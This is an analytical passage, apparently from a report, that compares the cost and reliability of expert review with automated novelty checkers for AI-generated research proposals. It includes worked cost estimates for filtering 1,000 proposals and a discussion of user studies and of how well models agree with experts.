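The figures for human work come from the two studies by Si and colleagues, and those for automated checks come from Liu and colleagues.

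| Work | Typical time | Price | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a proposal | 31.7 minutes | $25 | Five scores with reasons; a literature search was optional |
| Reviewing a finished project | 52.5 minutes | $50 | Scores for a short paper and its code |
| Carrying out a proposal | 103 hours | $20 an hour plus $600 | Experiments, code and a short paper |
| CoI-Agent's check | 19 seconds | $0.039 | One verdict from the judging model |
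| ClaimNov's final step | 2.6 seconds | $0.010 | One verdict on a prepared list of claims and matches |

The human times are averages and the automated ones are medians. Reviews of proposals took from five minutes to two hours. The pay works out at about $47 an hour for reviewing proposals, $57 for reviewing projects and $26 for carrying out an idea. Si and colleagues also covered computing costs and let participants keep their projects, which several later developed into papers. An employer that didn't offer these incentives would probably have to pay more.

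The prices for automated checks are incomplete. ClaimNov's $0.010 covers only the final verdict, not the extraction and comparison of claims before it. Liu and colleagues also ran a pilot in which a system generated an idea, checked it and tried again if the check rejected it. Over 40 ideas, ClaimNov cost $0.087 per idea and CoI-Agent $0.047, so ClaimNov was more expensive overall even though its verdict was cheaper. The pilot's reference pools held about 180 papers, and a larger pool would make ClaimNov's comparisons more expensive. Each proposal has two or three claims, and ClaimNov compares each with up to 37 earlier claims, so it may make about 90 small comparisons before the verdict.

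*GraphMind* (2025) describes a tool that evaluates the novelty of a whole paper in 62 to 86 seconds. Each evaluation costs from $0.02 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to $0.48 with GPT-4o. Gemini, the cheapest of the three models tested, also performed best.

None of these figures covers a thorough search for prior work. The closest evidence is from Gupta and Pruthi, whose experts often spent more than an hour on a single document, but that is not an average. Liu and colleagues call even comparing one idea with 20 supplied abstracts "extremely strenuous", but don't say how long it takes.

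Patent examiners do similar work when they search for earlier documents and decide whether any of them already describes an invention. The time they spend would be an imperfect guide to how long it takes to check a research idea, because examiners also handle legal questions and correspond with applicants, and because a patent application states exactly what it claims as new, which a research proposal often doesn't.

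### A thousand proposals

Suppose a group has 1,000 AI proposals, of which 240 (24%) are already published. That rate comes from Gupta and Pruthi's expert study, whose sample was small and unrepresentative. The group runs an automated filter, and an expert then spends 31.7 minutes on each proposal that passes.

Estimates of how well the filter works vary between studies. ClaimNov caught 96.6% of disguised papers with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the source was always in the pool. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's searches found an estimated 58% of the sources. On a handful of ordinary duplicates, a version of ClaimNov caught only one in nine. Because these inputs come from different studies with different proposals, the example shows how costs depend on the inputs but does not predict what a real group would spend.

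The number of proposals that pass is:

passing = 240 × (1 − catch rate) + 760 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With ClaimNov's best figures, about 8 of the 240 old proposals (240 × 0.034) and 749 of the 760 new ones (760 × 0.985) pass the check. If the search finds only 58% of the sources, the catch rate falls to 56% (0.58 × 0.966), while the false-alarm rate stays at 1.5%.

| Old proposals the filter catches | Proposals left | Old ones among them | Hours to read what is left |
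|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 528 |
| 96.6% | 757 | 8 (1%) | 400 |
| 56% | 854 | 106 (12%) | 451 |
| One in nine | 962 | 213 (22%) | 508 |

The last row is especially uncertain because one catch in nine cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 50%.

The best filter saves 128 hours, or about $6,100 at $25 a review. No filter could save much more without discarding new proposals, because someone still has to read the 760 new ones, which takes about 400 hours. The saving can't exceed the share of proposals that are old. Only 19% of the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated themselves had a confirmed source, so a perfect filter would have saved 19% of the reading.

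Computing adds little to the total cost. At the pilot's $0.087 per idea, running ClaimNov on all 1,000 proposals would cost $87, compared with $25,000 for the reviews. The main constraint is the number of qualified readers. At the 2024 study's average of 3.8 reviews per reviewer, the group would need about 263 reviewers without a filter and 199 with the best filter, even if each proposal had only one reader.

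To save much more time, the group has to read fewer of the proposals that pass or spend less time on each. Reading fewer means trusting the filter when it passes a proposal. A tool that supplied the closest papers and explained the overlap might shorten each reading. Cutting the average reading from 31.7 to 24 minutes would save as much time as the best filter, without discarding any proposals. Halving the 31.7 minutes would save 264 hours.

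### When a wrong verdict is expensive

Whether to trust the filter depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose the group reads nothing further and carries out 20 of the remaining proposals, picked at random. Participants in the study by Si and colleagues spent an average of 93.7 hours on an AI idea. At the study's rates, that is $2,474 per project, excluding computing and reviews.

| Old proposals the filter catches | Old ideas among 20 projects | Hours spent on them | Pay for them |
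|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 4.8 | 450 | $11,900 |
| 96.6% | 0.2 | 20 | $500 |
| 56% | 2.5 | 232 | $6,100 |
| One in nine | 4.4 | 416 | $11,000 |

The best filter prevents about 430 hours of work on old ideas, more than three times the reading time it saves, while the weakest prevents only 34 hours. Some work on old ideas may still be useful, for instance to test whether an earlier result holds up. But a group that wanted a new result will have spent more than two working weeks on each of these projects without getting one.

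Discarding new ideas looks cheap by comparison when a model writes them. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the filter rejects about 11 of the 760 new proposals, and a model can write 11 more for very little money. Replacing 11 human proposals would take about 60 hours and $3,300, based on the 2024 study, in which writers took an average of 5.5 hours and received $300 each. Some automated checks also discard far more new proposals. AI Scientist's check, for which Liu and colleagues measured a 51.8% false-alarm rate, would reject about 394 of the 760.

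An average price is also a poor measure of the loss of an exceptional idea. If false alarms are random, the chance that a filter discards the best new proposal equals its false-alarm rate, which is 1.5% for ClaimNov and almost 52% for AI Scientist. But false alarms can cluster around one topic, as most of ClaimNov's did, so a group could lose most of a promising line of research even when the filter's overall false-alarm rate is low.

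### What user studies measured

Finding out whether tools shorten the reading requires experiments with users. In *Scideator*, Radensky, Shahid and colleagues (2024) tested the Idea Novelty Checker as part of a larger tool for developing research ideas. Twenty-two computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, generated ideas, chose their two favourites, and then had five minutes to judge how novel the two were. Each participant did this once with the checker, which supplied related papers, a verdict and a reason, and once without it. They could use Semantic Scholar and a chatbot both times.

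The study could not show whether the checker saves time, because everyone had the same five minutes. It instead measured participants' confidence in their novelty judgments, which the checker did not significantly increase among the 17 whose sessions went as planned. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Participants tended to revise their novelty rating more when the checker called an idea "not novel". Radensky and colleagues take this as a sign that the checker helps scientists filter out unoriginal ideas. But the comparison shows only that the verdict influenced participants. To show that it helped them, the researchers would have needed to know which ideas were unoriginal. Participants also had only two and a half minutes per idea, hardly enough to read the papers the verdict was based on.

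Other evaluations measured agreement with experts. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), evaluators read an expert's novelty review of a paper and two AI-generated assessments. They chose which assessment came closer to the expert's reasoning and verdict, and which had better evidence and analysis. This can show which system writes more like an expert, but not how long a reviewer needs with either assessment or whether it would help them find more prior work. The user studies of ScholarEval and MemoNoveltyAgent also relied on people's judgments, in their case of how useful or how good the reports were.

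A detailed report can take more time to use than it saves. OpenNovelty, Zhang and colleagues' reporting tool, typically collects 60 to 80 papers for each submission. Spending half a minute on each abstract would take a reader 30 to 40 minutes, about as long as an entire review in the 2024 study. The report saves time only if the reader trusts its selection and looks closely at just a few papers. The team plans to expand from more than 500 conference submissions to over 2,000, which would be a good opportunity to time reviewers using the reports.

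A suitable experiment would give specialists proposals with known sources, some with a report and some without, and record how long they took and how many sources they identified. Both measurements are needed because a report that misses the source could save time by leading the reader to stop looking.

### Do AI tools remove the bottleneck?

To remove the bottleneck, AI tools would have to find the earlier source, judge it as experts do, and pass only proposals that nobody needs to recheck. The human work would also have to stop growing with the number of ideas. The evidence differs for each condition.

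Search tools are getting better at finding sources. The best team in the PAN competition found 96.3% of the sources in its first 100 results, though every source was certain to be in the collection. Finding more sources also takes more comparisons. Liu and colleagues examined 837 generated ideas that Claude Opus 4.6 had matched to an earlier paper in pools of up to 400 papers. When ClaimNov retrieved the ten closest earlier claims for each new claim, its evidence included the matching paper for 57% of the ideas. This rose to 82% with 40 claims and 91% with 80.

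When a check costs a few cents per idea, a group can afford many more comparisons. The extra computing is most likely to help with finding the source paper, as long as the index contains it and the initial search retrieves it.

Models agree with human judges fairly well when the question is narrow. Liu and colleagues had three people grade how far an earlier claim covers a new one, on ClaimNov's scale from 1 to 5. Pairs of annotators gave the same grade 41% of the time and were within one point of each other 74% of the time. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority's grade 49% of the time and came within one point 95% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it could be scored only on the 37 of 50 cases that had a majority grade, and these were probably easier.

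Models do much worse at scoring a whole idea. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a system in which several model roles argue for higher or lower novelty before settling on a score. On 50 ideas from Schopf and Färber's benchmark, its scores were off by an average of 1.26 points with Gemini and 1.16 with Qwen3. That was better than the 1.48 and 1.22 of the alternative it tested. However, the sample contained the five possible scores equally often, so a program that always answered "3" would be off by:

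(2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2

The system was therefore slightly worse than a constant answer with one model and slightly better with the other.

Newer models still disagree. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched arXiv and compared 415 proposed experiments with existing work. Claude labeled 28 as close variants and none as equivalent to existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 115 as close variants and two as equivalent. Agreement was low (kappa 0.27). If an expert spent 31.7 minutes checking each close variant or equivalent, the work would take about 15 hours with Claude's labels and 62 with GPT-6.1 Sol's. It is unclear from the labels alone whether Claude missed many variants or GPT-6.1 Sol flagged too many.

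People can agree better than this when they share a rule and a set of papers. Two members of Radensky and colleagues' team judged 51 ideas using only the supplied papers and gave the same verdict on 43, with a kappa of 0.68. They had worked out the definition together and had already seen 17 of the ideas, so other experts might agree less often. Still, this suggests that disagreement among experts doesn't fully explain the models' poor performance.

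**Passing proposals without a recheck.** Whether a recheck is worthwhile depends on what share of the passing ideas are old. At the reviewers' rate of pay, an hour's search by a specialist costs about $47, while a project on an old idea costs $2,474. If 1% of the passing ideas are old, the expected loss per project is about $25, so even a perfect search would cost more than it saved. If 12% are old, the expected loss is about $297, and at 22% it is about $544, so a good search is clearly worth the money at either rate.

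The dividing line is about 2% (47 / 2,474 = 0.019). To get below it, the filter in the example would have to catch about 94% of the old proposals while keeping its low false-alarm rate. ClaimNov did this only for disguised papers, and a filter whose search finds 58% of the sources can't catch that many, however good its judge is. For now, an hour's search is therefore a sensible precaution before a project of more than 90 hours.

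A second check is more likely to help if it searches another index, describes the method in different words or uses another kind of judge. The same check run again will usually miss whatever it missed the first time. When Liu and colleagues reran ClaimNov's verdicts on the same 474 inputs, only three or four changed each time.

Even with a filter, doubling the number of proposals doubles the reading if experts read everything that passes, and the supply of experts doesn't grow to match. *NoveltyScope* cites an estimate that researchers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. It also cites a modelling study of biomedical research in which 20% of the researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews.

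The group could instead choose the most promising proposals first and search for prior work only on those. To end up with 20 new ideas when 24% are old, it would have to check about 26 proposals:

20 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 26

Checking only the 26 chosen proposals, at an hour each, takes 26 hours of expert work instead of 528, whether the system has written 1,000 proposals or 10,000. The best filter would reduce the 26 hours to about 20. Checking late therefore saves far more time than filtering early, but only if a person or a program can choose the 26 without reading all the others.

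An expert who makes that choice by giving every proposal a full review still spends the 528 hours. A model can make it cheaply, but the ranking method that Si and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on proposals. It did better on 1,200 ICLR submissions, which were papers with results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs, and after five rounds of comparisons, its top ten papers had an average review score of 6.42, compared with 4.69 for its bottom ten.
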